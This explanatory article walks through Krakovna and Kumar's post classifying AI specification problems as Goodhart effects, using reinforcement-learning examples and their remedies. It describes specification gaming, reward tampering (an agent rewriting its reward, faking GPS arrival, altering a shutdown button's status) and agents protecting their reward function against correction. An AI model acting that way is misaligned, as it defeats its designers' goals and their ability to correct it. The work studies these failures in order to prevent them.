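# Krakovna and Kumar's classification of specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law

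## Which two classifications of AI failures does the post join?

*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* is a short post by Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar. They published it in August 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, and on Krakovna's blog. It joins two classifications of AI failures. One comes from DeepMind and sorts failures by the stage at which a system departs from its designer's wishes. The other sorts them by the mechanism through which a measure stops tracking what it is meant to measure, a breakdown known as Goodhart's Law. Krakovna and Kumar claim that design problems, where the stated objective departs from what the designer wants, are regressional and extremal Goodhart effects. They classify emergent problems, where the system's behaviour departs from the stated objective,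 as causal Goodhart effects.

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. An agent is a program that acts in an environment over a series of steps. At each step it takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. In reinforcement learning, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes it, the user also supplies a reward function, a rule that returns a number at every step. The agent's task is to choose actions that maximize the average of those numbers, or a sum that gives later ones less weight. Anything the designer cares about but leaves out of the reward function has no effect on the agent's score.

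A reward function is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to write down. Systems that learn in other ways have proxies too. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Amazon wanted the tool to rate strong candidates highly, and its engineers trained it on the résumés of people the company had already hired. After several months, they found that it marked applicants down for wording such as "women's chess club captain". Krakovna and Kumar write U* for the true objective (here, the candidate's strength) and U for the proxy that the system optimises instead (similarity to past hires).

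### Specification, robustness and assurance

In September 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers opened a blog with a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, who divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance (the SRA framework). Krakovna announced the post on the LessWrong forum under the username Vika. The announcement, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), includes Ortega and Maini's caution that their views "will inevitably evolve over time".

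*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) uses a robot vacuum cleaner to illustrate all three areas. Suppose its makers reward it for collecting dirt. If it punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever, that is a specification failure, because the reward allows behaviour that nobody wanted. If it breaks a vase because vases were absent from its training data and it doesn't know they are fragile, that is a robustness failure. Assurance concerns whether people can understand and control the robot, for instance whether they can interpret its decisions and switch it off safely when something goes wrong.

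Krakovna and Kumar address the specification area, which they describe as defining the purpose of a system, or setting its incentives. The SRA framework distinguishes three specifications of an agent's objective. The ideal specification is a hypothetical, perfect description of what the human designer wants. The design specification is the objective the designer states for the agent. The revealed specification is the objective an observer could infer from the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes them as wishes, blueprint and behaviour.

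Rudner and Toner's example is a robot that has to move a mug. Ideally it moves the mug from one place to another within a certain time and breaks neither the mug nor anything else. The designer has to turn this into mathematics, perhaps a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. What the robot then does in a real room is the revealed specification, and it may expose mistakes in the formula. (Rudner and Toner equate the revealed specification with the behaviour itself, whereas Krakovna and Kumar mean an objective inferred from it. The inference need not have a single answer: *Goal Misgeneralization* concedes that, on its own definition of a goal, no unique revealed objective exists.)

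Problems can arise in either of the two gaps between the three specifications. A design problem is a gap between the ideal specification and the design specification. Side effects are the usual example. If someone wants a robot to carry a box across a room and states an objective that mentions only the box, a robot that knocks over a vase in its way still fully satisfies the objective. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls this gap misspecification, and its use of "specification" covers the training environment and the learning algorithm as well as the reward function.

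An emergent problem is a gap between the design specification and the revealed specification. The designer may have stated a good objective, but the agent's behaviour still serves a different one. Krakovna and Kumar's example is tampering, where an agent raises its measured reward by interfering with whatever computes or informs that reward, as a cleaning robot would if it covered its own dirt sensor.

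An earlier DeepMind paper, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), used only two categories. Krakovna and Ortega both co-wrote it. The paper presents a set of small grids on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Each grid has a reward function that the agent observes and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that scores what the designers really want. Krakovna and Kumar call the reward U and the hidden score U*. Leike and colleagues class a problem as one of robustness if the two functions are identical and as one of specification if they differ.

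Their board for side effects shows the difference. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 point per step, so the reward favours the shortest route. That route pushes a box into a position from which the agent cannot move it back. The hidden function subtracts a further 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Across the boards, the two learning agents that the team tested maximised the visible reward quite well, but their hidden scores on the specification problems were poor. The team had expected this because neither agent had any mechanism for inferring an objective it could not observe. This two-way test is exact, but it only compares what the designer wants with the reward. It does not cover the case where the designer has stated the right objective and the agent has corrupted its implementation. The SRA framework's term for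 this case is "emergent problem".

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about Britain's experience of managing the money supply, remarking that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Later writers have applied Goodhart's Law so widely that its meaning has become vague. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment, proposed that the name covers at least four separate mechanisms. He and David Manheim turned the proposal into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They use "Goodhart effect" for any case where optimising a proxy destroys its statistical relationship to the goal, and admit that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

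Their models include a regulator, meaning anyone who steers a system by a measure. The regulator wants states of the world where U* is high but doesn't fully know U*, so they set a threshold for U and permit only states that exceed it. A higher threshold means stronger optimisation. In Krakovna and Kumar's version, the AI agent is the regulator because it does the maximising.

**Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise:

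U = U* + X

A state with a very high U probably has a high U*, but it probably also has a high X, because both help it over the threshold. The regulator therefore gets less than the measure promised. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the size of the shortfall when goal and noise are independent and normally distributed. The expected true value, given a proxy score of u, is

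E[U* | U = u] = E[U*] + (u − E[U*] − E[X]) × Var(U*) / (Var(U*) + Var(X))

If the true value and the noise are both standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1). A proxy score of 4 then predicts a true value of 2, and the other half of the score is, on average, noise. Only about one state in 430 scores 4 or higher. If the noise variance is 2 instead, the same score predicts a true value of about 1.3.

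But a score of 6 still predicts more than a score of 4 does (3 against 2, in the standard case). If this is the only effect, optimising harder still helps, and the regulator's only mistake is expecting too much. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable because any inexact measure causes it. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, gives a simpler example from basketball. Height helps, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, who was six foot three.

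**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when strong optimisation carries the system into a region where the old relationship between the proxy U and the true value U* no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. One is model insufficiency, in which the regulator has learned a simplified relationship that is roughly right for ordinary states and wrong for unusual ones. Suppose the truth is U* = x − x²/100, and someone who has only seen values of x between 0 and 5 settles on the proxy U = x. Within that range, the omitted term x²/100 never exceeds 0.25, which is too small to notice. At x = 100, however, the proxy is 100 and the true value is 0.

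In a change of regime, the learned relationship is correct where the regulator observed it, but a different one applies beyond some boundary. Below the boundary, U* equals U plus one constant, and above it, U* equals U plus a different constant. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so the usual link between measured speed and damage fails in a storm. MIRI's basketball example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, who needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and judges extremal effects harder to anticipate because the change comes suddenly as optimisation increases.

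**Causal** effects require an intervention, an act that changes how the variables are related, whereas so far the regulator has only selected among states. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three such effects.

- The regulator intervenes on a shared cause of U and U*. Two school tests correlate partly because both reward general skill at taking tests. A teacher who drills that skill may raise both scores, but what correlation remains comes from other factors and is probably weaker, which makes each test a poorer guide to the other.
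- The regulator intervenes on an intermediary, a variable through which U* influences U. Learning shapes a pupil's answers, and the answers determine the grade. Correcting the answer sheets before marking them lifts the grade and leaves the learning where it was.
- The regulator sets the metric directly, as when a teacher simply changes the grades.

This can happen even when people understand the system well. For example, someone who builds windmills according to an accurate model of wind speeds can make the model inaccurate, because enough windmills in one area slow the wind.

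The same symptom can have different causes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a useful example, the length of a chatbot's answers. Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict human ratings and so serves as U. If longer answers are better within the range covered by the reward model's training data, but stop being better beyond it, an agent that writes ever longer answers runs into an extremal effect. But length and quality may only share a cause, such as how informative the answer is. In that case, padding an answer never improves it, and the effect is causal. The overlong answers alone would not show which effect had occurred.

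In what Manheim and Garrabrant call **adversarial misalignment**, a second actor with its own goal W knows which measure the regulator will use and acts on that knowledge beforehand. Their model again has U = U* + X. The second actor first favours states where the product W·X is large. If X averages zero, this achieves nothing by itself, because the product is large both where W and X are high and where both are strongly negative. The regulator then selects for high U, which tends to keep the states with high X. Among the states the second actor has favoured, those also have high W, so the regulator's selection serves the second actor's goal.

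The other adversarial case, the Cobra effect, involves incentives and is named after a story about colonial India that may not be true. In the story, British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. In the model, the regulator adds U to what the other actor already wants, and that actor finds another cause of U, such as breeding, that the regulator had overlooked or assumed was constant. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a non-causal version, in which the paid actor selects hard on the measure and causes an extremal effect or worsens a regressional one. Adversarial effects thus work through the other three mechanisms, but are distinguished by who does the optimising and why. Krakovna and Kumar's two-sentence claim does not cover them.

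### Why a single scheme?

Krakovna and Kumar reasoned that problems with an agent's incentives are instances of Goodhart's Law, and that the specification part of the SRA framework should therefore correspond to the Goodhart effects. To make the two correspond, they added two levels to the framework, one on each side of the design specification. They wanted to combine the existing breakdowns of the field into one coherent picture, and hoped that consistent classes would help researchers find solutions for a whole class of problems at once, including problems nobody had yet identified.

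The hope is reasonable to the extent that the right remedy depends on the mechanism. *Embedded Agency* recommends a Bayesian estimate for regressional effects, which discounts a high score for the noise it probably contains. This remedy works against extremal effects only if one can trust one's probabilities about states that nobody has observed, and it does nothing to stop an agent from rewriting its own reward. The SRA framework shows where a failure arises between what the designer wants and what the system does, but it doesn't include the mechanisms on Manheim and Garrabrant's list, which are not tied to stages in making an AI system. If the two classifications correspond, a designer who knows where a failure arose also knows which kind of remedy to try, even if the failure is unprecedented.

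## How does each gap between specifications produce its own Goodhart effect?

Krakovna and Kumar add two levels to the SRA framework, which turns its two gaps into four. The original two were too few because each covers more than one mechanism. A design problem can be regressional or extremal, and an emergent problem can come from an agent that rewrites its own reward or from one that has learned badly.

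The **model specification** lies between the ideal and design specifications. It is the closest approximation to the designer's wishes within a chosen formalism, such as a specification language or a class of models. In reinforcement learning, the designer has to pick a reward function over the states the environment distinguishes, and the model specification is the best such function. The designer may never find it, and the function they choose is the design specification.

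The **implementation specification** lies between the design and the revealed specification. A design describes at a high level what the system should execute. An implementation is something a computer can run, such as a Linux program file, and it includes the code of the environment as well as the agent's. (Krakovna and Kumar add that one could insert further levels here, such as pseudocode.)

| Gap | Problem | Goodhart effect | Example |
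|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal–model | Model design: the formalism cannot express everything wanted | Regressional | A reward that cannot make noise matter only at night |
| Model–design | Specification gaming | Extremal (change of regime) | A racing boat circles for points |
| Model–design | Side effects | Extremal (model insufficiency) | A robot breaks a vase that its reward ignores |
| Design–implementation | Tampering | Causal | An agent switches its reward from diamonds to rocks |
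| Implementation–revealed | Robustness problems | None assigned | Unsafe exploration |

### Ideal to model: the limits of the formalism

Some tasks are easy to specify, such as choosing which tiles in a CAPTCHA test contain a traffic light (mentioned in a brief from Georgetown's CSET). For many others, it is hard to express the designer's intentions in precise mathematics. Designers also deliberately accept limits on what they can express, because a more expressive formalism may be too hard to compute with. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), for instance, considers only reward functions that are weighted sums of the features of a robot's route.

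An example with invented numbers shows the effect of such a limit. A household robot can take a quick, noisy route or a slow, quiet one. The time saved by the noisy route is worth 5 points. Its noise does no harm by day but 8 points of harm at night. The formalism allows one weight for time and one for noise, and has no feature for the hour. If days and nights are equally common, the noise does 4 points of harm on average, so a natural choice is to subtract 4 for it. The robot then always takes the noisy route, because that route scores 5 − 4 = 1 and the quiet one scores 0. Under U*, the noisy route is worth 5 by day and −3 at night, an average of 1. A noise penalty above 5 would make the robot always take the quiet route, for an average of 0. The ideal policy, which takes the noisy route by day and the quiet one at night, averages 2.5, but no choice of the two weights produces it.

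Krakovna and Kumar class this loss as regressional because selecting for U also selects for the difference between U and U*. At night the robot picks the noisy route because U scores it too highly. If the proxy maximum (the behaviour that is best by U) differs from the intended maximum (the behaviour that is best by U*), an agent that fully optimises U will miss the intended maximum. More careful tuning doesn't help, so the designer needs a richer formalism, here one with a clock, and the resources to use it.

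### Model to design: a badly chosen proxy

In this gap, the designer chose a poor proxy even though the formalism could have expressed a better one. Designers often try to make U reach its maximum at the intended maximum. Krakovna and Kumar distinguish two ways this can go wrong.

Their example of **specification gaming** is a boat-racing game. The designer wants the boat to follow the track and rewards it for hitting blocks along the way. The agent discovers that it can circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that finishing the race earns 30 proxy points, small departures from the racing line earn slightly fewer, and circling earns 50. Finishing is then a local maximum of U, while circling is the global maximum. A regulator who accepts any strategy with at least 25 points still admits boats that finish, but raising the threshold to 40 leaves only boats that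 circle.

When an agent races in ordinary ways, a higher score goes with a better race. Circling is outside the range of behaviour the designer wrote the reward for, and the correlation breaks down there, so Krakovna and Kumar call this a change of regime. They use "specification gaming" more narrowly than *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which applies the term to any behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

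With **side effects**, the intended maximum is a global maximum of the proxy U, but other outcomes tie with it. For example, two routes across a room might both score 10 on U, though one breaks a vase. If U* counts the broken vase as a loss of 5, the true values are 10 and 5. U doesn't depend on whether the vase breaks, so the agent has no reason to prefer either route. The number of ties grows with the number of things the designer left out. If U ignores ten independent yes-or-no facts about the room, and the designer cares about all of them, then 1,024 outcomes tie for the highest score and only one is best by U*. Krakovna and Kumar attribute this to model insufficiency, because U lacks terms that U* contains.

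Exact ties are a special case, though. In the box-pushing grid from DeepMind's 2017 gridworlds paper, the harmful route is also the shortest, so it earns strictly more reward than the intended route. The intended route is therefore not a global maximum of U, which makes this standard example of a side effect more like the boat race than the vase.

#### Taking the proxy less literally

The post's remedies for proxy design are quantilization, inverse reward design and impact measures, which all make the agent rely less on U.

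Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed **quantilization** as an alternative to maximising. The abstract of Taylor's paper mentions an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as a record of human behaviour. It ranks those actions by U, keeps the top fraction q, and picks among them at random in proportion to how common they were, so no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. According to *when to use quantilization*, a post on the LessWrong forum, no other method does better by U under that limit.

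Suppose that out of 1,000 human players, one circles for points and the rest finish the race. A maximiser that learns from these games always circles. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring games, so it circles 1% of the time. This approach suits an extremal effect because the agent mostly stays where U and U* still agree. But its safety depends on how safely people behaved in the data. If people break a vase on one walk in 20, the same quantilizer may break one on half of its walks.

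**Inverse reward design** treats the reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She never thinks of lava, and the robot later meets some. Their central assumption is that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. In the notation used here:

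P(U | U*, training environment) ∝ exp(β × E[U* of the behaviour that U produces there])

The number β is the robot's estimate of how good the designer is at this job. Bayes' rule then inverts the formula to give a probability for each possible U*. In a world without lava, rewards that give lava a weight of −10, 0 or +10 all produce the same routes, so Alice's reward gives the robot no information about which weight she meant. If the robot also plans cautiously, it goes around the lava.

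Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grids, where a robot that took the reward literally drove straight through the lava and their robot avoided it. They also tested a version of specification gaming in which two sensors gave matching readings for target cells during training. In the test, one sensor classified some cells as targets while the other classified them as grass. The literal robot went to those cells, while theirs chose a target that both sensors identified. The method addresses both kinds of proxy failure, but the robot needs information about which environments the designer had in mind. It also needs cautious planning, since uncertainty alone would not have kept it out of the lava.

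**Impact measures** add a term to U to represent preferences the designer forgot, usually a penalty for changing the surroundings. They suit side effects best. With a penalty of 1 for breaking something, the route that avoids the vase scores 10 and the route that breaks it scores 9. The penalty doesn't have to match the true loss of 5, because any positive penalty breaks the tie. If the harmful route is also shorter, the penalty has to outweigh the steps saved. A penalty would do little to stop the boat from circling, because the boat gains 20 points that way and can do it without disturbing its surroundings more than a boat that finishes.

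### Design to implementation: tampering

A designer may state exactly the right objective and still run code that lets the agent change it. Tampering exploits such flaws. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, mention a bug in some Super Mario environments that lets a player execute arbitrary code through the right sequence of moves, which could in principle redefine the score. (Their co-author Kumar is the Kumar of the 2019 post.)

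Krakovna and Kumar draw the causal structure as

U* → U ← W

The left-hand arrow represents the intended effect, that success at the task raises the measured reward. W is any other variable that affects U without involving U*, and an agent tampers when it intervenes on W. Krakovna and Kumar list four candidates for W: the parameters of the reward function, the human feedback from which a system learns its reward, the parameters that determine what the agent observes, and the status of a shutdown button.

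The right-hand arrow makes the effect causal only if the agent acts on W. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a regulator who overlooks an additional cause of the proxy, and only selects states by their score, gets a worse regressional effect or an extremal one.

In the Rocks & Diamonds environment, U* is the number of diamonds that the agent delivers to a goal area. Suppose, for illustration, that two diamonds and five rocks are within reach. An agent that delivers both diamonds gets U = U* = 2. If it first switches the reward from diamonds to rocks and then delivers the five rocks, it gets U = 5 and U* = 0. Tampering doesn't always lower U*. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) describes a variant in which the agent does best by making both objects give reward and collecting everything. With the same quantities, U* would stay at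 2, but the proxy U would rise to 7 and no longer measure the task.

Everitt and Hutter distinguish gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the objective without changing it, from tampering, in which the agent changes the objective to match reality. They analyse tampering with causal influence diagrams, in which nodes stand for variables and arrows for causal influence. Krakovna and Kumar had both worked with Everitt on *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), which draws the agent's decisions as squares and the quantities it maximises as diamonds.

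An agent may have reason to tamper with any variable on a path of arrows from its action to a later reward. The exception is a variable that affects reward only through the agent's later actions, because the agent can gain from it only as a source of information. In Rocks & Diamonds, one path runs through the positions of the objects, which is how the user wants the agent to earn reward. Another runs through the reward function's parameters. A remedy changes the agent's objective to remove the unwanted path.

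#### Cutting the path

Everitt and Hutter prefer removing the incentive to tamper over protecting the reward function, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways round most defences. Their simplest remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, in which the agent judges every future outcome by the reward function it has now. Five rocks are worth 0 by the current function and two diamonds are worth 2, so the agent gains nothing by switching to a function that rewards rocks. It also can't alter the current function, which was in place before it acted. When Everitt and colleagues tried this on a small grid, the standard agent quickly learned to tamper and collected more reward, while the modified agent did much better at collecting diamonds.

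An agent that expects to follow a different reward function later has a reason to protect its current one, even if its user wants to correct that function. Everitt and Hutter avoid this by having the agent plan as if it will always follow its current function. Such an agent neither seeks nor resists a change, provided that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and depends only on the state of the task.

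The post names two remedies of this kind. Under **approval-direction**, the agent chooses the action that a human overseer would rate most highly, instead of the one that leads to the most reward later. Rewriting the reward function benefits an agent only through later rewards, so an agent that ignores them has no incentive to do it. However, the overseer must recognise tampering when judging the action.

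**Counterfactual variables** replace something the agent can influence with what it would have been if the agent had behaved differently. Everitt and Hutter give an example in which W is human feedback. An agent has two turns. An expert has truthfully told it that the user wants diamonds, and each attempt to find one succeeds a quarter of the time, so two attempts give an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. But the agent can also consult a fool, who always answers "rock", and the reward follows the latest answer. An ordinary agent therefore spends its first turn asking the fool and its second picking up a rock, which never fails and gives a reward of 1.

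The counterfactual agent scores its plans by the feedback it would have received under a fixed, safe policy that never visits the fool. That feedback is "diamond" whatever the agent does, so the rock is worth 0 and the agent looks for diamonds. This method requires someone to supply a safe policy, and the agent needs a causal model good enough to predict what would have happened under it.

Everitt and Hutter's designs don't help with the boat, because its current reward function still gives 50 for circling and 30 for finishing. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that the designs leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function. This is good evidence for separating the two gaps, since fixing one doesn't fix the other.

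The boundary between tampering and gaming is less clear when the agent interferes with its observations. Everitt and Hutter imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to have arrived, and stops driving. This is tampering under Krakovna and Kumar's classification, because they list the observation parameters as a possible W. Everitt and Hutter also call it a type of gaming, in which the reward function is unchanged but receives a false input.

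### Implementation to revealed: robustness

An agent's behaviour can fall short of its objective even when the objective is right and the code is sound. Krakovna and Kumar assign this gap to the robustness part of the SRA framework and give unsafe exploration as an example. An agent that learns by trial and error may have to break a vase before it discovers that breaking vases loses points, even though its reward is correct. Mesa-optimization also belongs to this gap. It occurs when a trained model searches for ways to reach an objective that may differ from the one it was trained on.

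Krakovna and Kumar don't assign a single Goodhart effect to the gap between the design and revealed specifications. Their opening claim that emergent problems are causal Goodhart effects therefore applies to tampering, but not to everything in the gap.

### Selection and control

Krakovna and Kumar support the mapping with a distinction that Abram Demski of MIRI drew in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process repeatedly tries candidates and learns how good each one is, and only its final output matters. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that might look for good settings of a neural network. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world. Every decision matters and changes which options remain.

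Only the causal effects in the mapping require an intervention. According to Krakovna and Kumar, a selection process generates the design specification, and a control process, the agent acting in its environment, generates the revealed specification. Design problems would then be difficulties with selection and emergent problems difficulties with control, which matches the mapping.

The argument is suggestive, but Demski doubted that selection and control are two separate kinds of system. A chess program is a controller because it has to play one game well, yet it chooses each move by searching through many possibilities. People also often use search to design controllers. Demski thought selection and control might be two ways of analysing the same system, but admitted to still being somewhat confused about the issue. The boat-racing agent fits both descriptions, since its training can be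 a search through many strategies but it gets only one run in any given race. Its circling is an extremal effect produced by the agent's own optimisation, so the link between design problems and selection is looser than the mapping requires.

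## Where does the mapping fail or stay uncertain?

At the end of their post, Krakovna and Kumar weren't sure that the model specification separates regressional from extremal effects, and they could not say where adversarial effects belong. They also asked readers to tell them which correspondences were wrong.

### The border between regressional and extremal effects

Krakovna and Kumar's first worry is that a badly chosen formalism may depart systematically from the ideal specification, and that systematic errors lead to extremal effects. Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 definitions make this worry more serious, because they count an over-simple proxy as model insufficiency, and therefore as extremal, even if the regulator chose it only because "a simpler measure was preferred". This closely resembles the ideal–model gap, where a designer accepts a limited formalism because a richer one is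 too hard to compute with.

Suppose the true value of doing x units of some activity is U* = 4x − x², but the formalism allows only straight lines. The designer has seen the cases x = 0, 1 and 2, all equally common. The model specification is then the line with the smallest mean squared error, U = 2x + 1/3, which is never wrong by more than 2/3 in those cases. An agent that can raise x to 4 gets a proxy score of 8.3 and a true value of 0. The whole failure comes from the gap between the true value and the model specification, which the mapping calls regressional, but its effect is extremal.

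Manheim and Garrabrant's discussion of overlooked causes partly supports the mapping. If an overlooked factor varies in the same way as the noise the regulator already assumed, it only makes the regressional effect worse. If its distribution is different, it causes model insufficiency, and if its influence is nonlinear, it causes a change of regime. The ideal–model gap can therefore be regressional when the features missing from the formalism behave like noise. The household robot whose reward doesn't account for the time of day comes close to this, since night falls regardless of what the robot does.

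Even that case doesn't match the standard regressional model, as a short calculation shows (it appears in neither work). Suppose the designer may use any function of the features in the formalism and picks the one with the smallest mean squared error. That function is the average true value given the features:

U = E[U* | features]

Averaging over all states with the same score then gives

E[U* | U = u] = u

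A proxy score of 4 predicts a true value of 4, whereas in the standard model with equal variances it predicted 2. The household robot fits this pattern, since U gives the noisy route a score of 1, which is also its average true value (5 by day and −3 at night). A clock would have let the robot do better, but U does not overestimate the route's average value. Selecting for a high U does not select for the difference between U and U*, because that difference averages zero at every score. Yet both works define the regressional effect as selection for that difference.

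The guarantee holds only for the conditions the designer fitted U to. If the robot moves to a household where three-quarters of its trips are at night, the noisy route is worth −1 on average, but U still scores it at 1. Random error also reappears if the designer estimates U from limited data, because the agent then favours options that the estimate overrates by chance. But a designer who makes such errors has failed to match the model specification, and Krakovna and Kumar assign that failure to the next gap, which they call extremal, so the boundary between the two gaps is unclear in both directions.

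#### Does regressional error belong under Goodhart's Law?

A LessWrong post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that regressional effects are not Goodhart effects at all. In the basketball example, seven-foot players may still be better on average than players who are six foot three. Height was a decent but imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse at the top of the range. The critic would reserve the name "Goodhart's Law" for failures beyond the error that any imperfect measure brings, but concedes that people may underestimate how large that error is even when two variables are highly correlated.

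If the critic is right, no Goodhart effect corresponds to the first gap. But the argument holds only if the measure stays equally good at the highest scores, and noise alone can prevent that. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied chatbots trained on a reward learned from human feedback. Developers usually penalise such a model for drifting from its behaviour before this training. If the error in the reward is light-tailed, meaning large errors quickly become very rare, loosening the penalty can raise true value without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some ways of behaving earn an arbitrarily high reward but have no more true value than the original model.

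An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the true value of a plan is standard normal, and a grading bug adds 100 points to one plan in 1,000, regardless of quality. Among plans that score above 2, the average true value is about 2.3. Above 3, it falls to 1.9, because the bug now accounts for over two-fifths of the plans that pass. Above 10, practically every plan that passes does so because of the bug, and the average true value is back to 0. Heavy-tailed error works like an endless series of such bugs, each rarer and larger than the one before.

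Kwa and colleagues measured actual reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, but they warned that future sources of reward might be different. A regressional effect can be mild or can cancel all the benefit of optimising, depending on how heavy the error's tails are, and neither classification records this property.

The uncertain border may matter little in practice if the same remedies work on both sides of it. Manheim (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, treats both regressional and extremal effects as problems of over-optimisation. Manheim recommends limiting how hard the system optimises, or using a metric that people can correct as they go, and expects strategies for one effect to help with the other. A designer who misjudged which of the first two gaps was at fault might then still choose a suitable remedy. That would make the classification somewhat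 less useful, because its purpose was to tell apart problems that need different solutions.

### Who is the optimiser?

In Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper, a causal effect comes from the regulator's own intervention, and an adversarial effect comes from an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. In a footnote, they say that their example of a teacher who changes grades is causal only if the teacher is the regulator. If the teacher is someone else's agent, they call it "a different case".

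By that rule, tampering looks adversarial. A designer who gives an agent a reward is like a regulator who offers an incentive, and a reinforcement-learning agent has no goal other than U. In the Cobra effect, the agent raises U through a cause that the regulator overlooked. In Rocks & Diamonds, that cause is the parameters of the reward function. Krakovna and Kumar don't discuss the Cobra effect, but their main example of a causal effect matches it at every step.

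Taken at face value, though, this objection would make every failure of a reward-maximising agent adversarial, and the label would no longer distinguish anything. The boat that circles for points is also responding to an incentive, and Manheim and Garrabrant have a non-causal Cobra effect for such cases. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* makes a related complaint, that the adversarial category is very broad and refers to agents, while the other categories are statistical. Manheim replied that the paper had admitted this category was less clear. He added that, according to his later paper on multi-agent systems, every multi-agent failure is also a single-agent failure, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

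On that view, who optimises and how the proxy fails are separate questions, so a failure can be both adversarial and causal. Manheim and Garrabrant call the Cobra effect "a form of causal Goodhart". Krakovna and Kumar can keep tampering in its current category as long as their labels describe only how the proxy fails.

A second reply is that the agent may itself be the regulator. Manheim allows for this, writing that causal mistakes can occur as soon as a regulator, "Machine Learning, AI, or otherwise", may act freely on a complex system. But Manheim has in mind a regulator that pursues the true goal and misjudges the consequences. Someone who kills birds to protect a crop, for example, may find that the birds had also been eating other pests. An agent that switches its reward from diamonds to rocks has misjudged nothing, because it gets more of what it maximises, so the error is the designer's.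 The remedy therefore differs, since a better causal model would have saved the crop but would make the agent better at tampering.

Krakovna and Kumar call an effect adversarial only if an agent with a different goal exploits U to serve that goal, so an agent whose only goal is U doesn't qualify. They reason that an adversary can exploit any difference between U* and U through the other three effects, so adversarial effects can probably occur anywhere between the ideal and the implementation specification. One of the two later recalled first thinking of adversarial effects as emergent problems, then dropping the idea on reflection. An applicant who wanted a high rating from Amazon's résumé tool might copy the wording of past hires, which exploits a poor proxy, or break into the software and change the rating, which exploits the implementation. Knowing that a failure is adversarial therefore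 doesn't show where it arose, although the mapping does give a location for the other three effects.

### Mesa-optimization and its four pairings

After publishing the post, Krakovna and Kumar moved mesa-optimization from the design–implementation gap to the implementation–revealed gap. They reasoned that learning can go wrong in this way even if the implementation specification matches the ideal one.

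The concept comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training is a search for network settings θ that score well on a base objective, such as expected reward. The resulting network may carry out a search of its own, for actions that score well on a different, mesa-objective. If it does so perfectly, the relation between the two is

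θ* = argmax E[O_base(π_θ)] over θ, where π_θ = argmax E[O_mesa(π | θ)] over π

Here π is a way of behaving, and π_θ is the behaviour of a network with settings θ. Training rewards the network for its behaviour and never directly examines O_mesa, the objective the network has learned. Suppose an agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach red things. If so, it would go to some other red object in a maze with blue doors. Neither the reward nor the code in this example contains a flaw, which supports the updated placement.

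Krakovna and Kumar then turn to the relation between the training process and the model it produces. They pair four kinds of imperfect alignment with the four Goodhart effects. Here the base objective corresponds to U* and the mesa-objective to U. The cleaning robots in the table are Hubinger and colleagues' examples.

| Kind of alignment | Behaviour in training | Later failure | Goodhart effect |
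|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | The model pursues the base objective as closely as the network can represent it | The remaining error affects its choices | Regressional |
| Side-effect | A robot maximises how often it sweeps a dusty floor, which cleans the floor | It scatters the dust and sweeps again | Extremal |
| Instrumental | A robot maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner, so it cleans the floor | It vacuums the soil from a potted plant | Causal |
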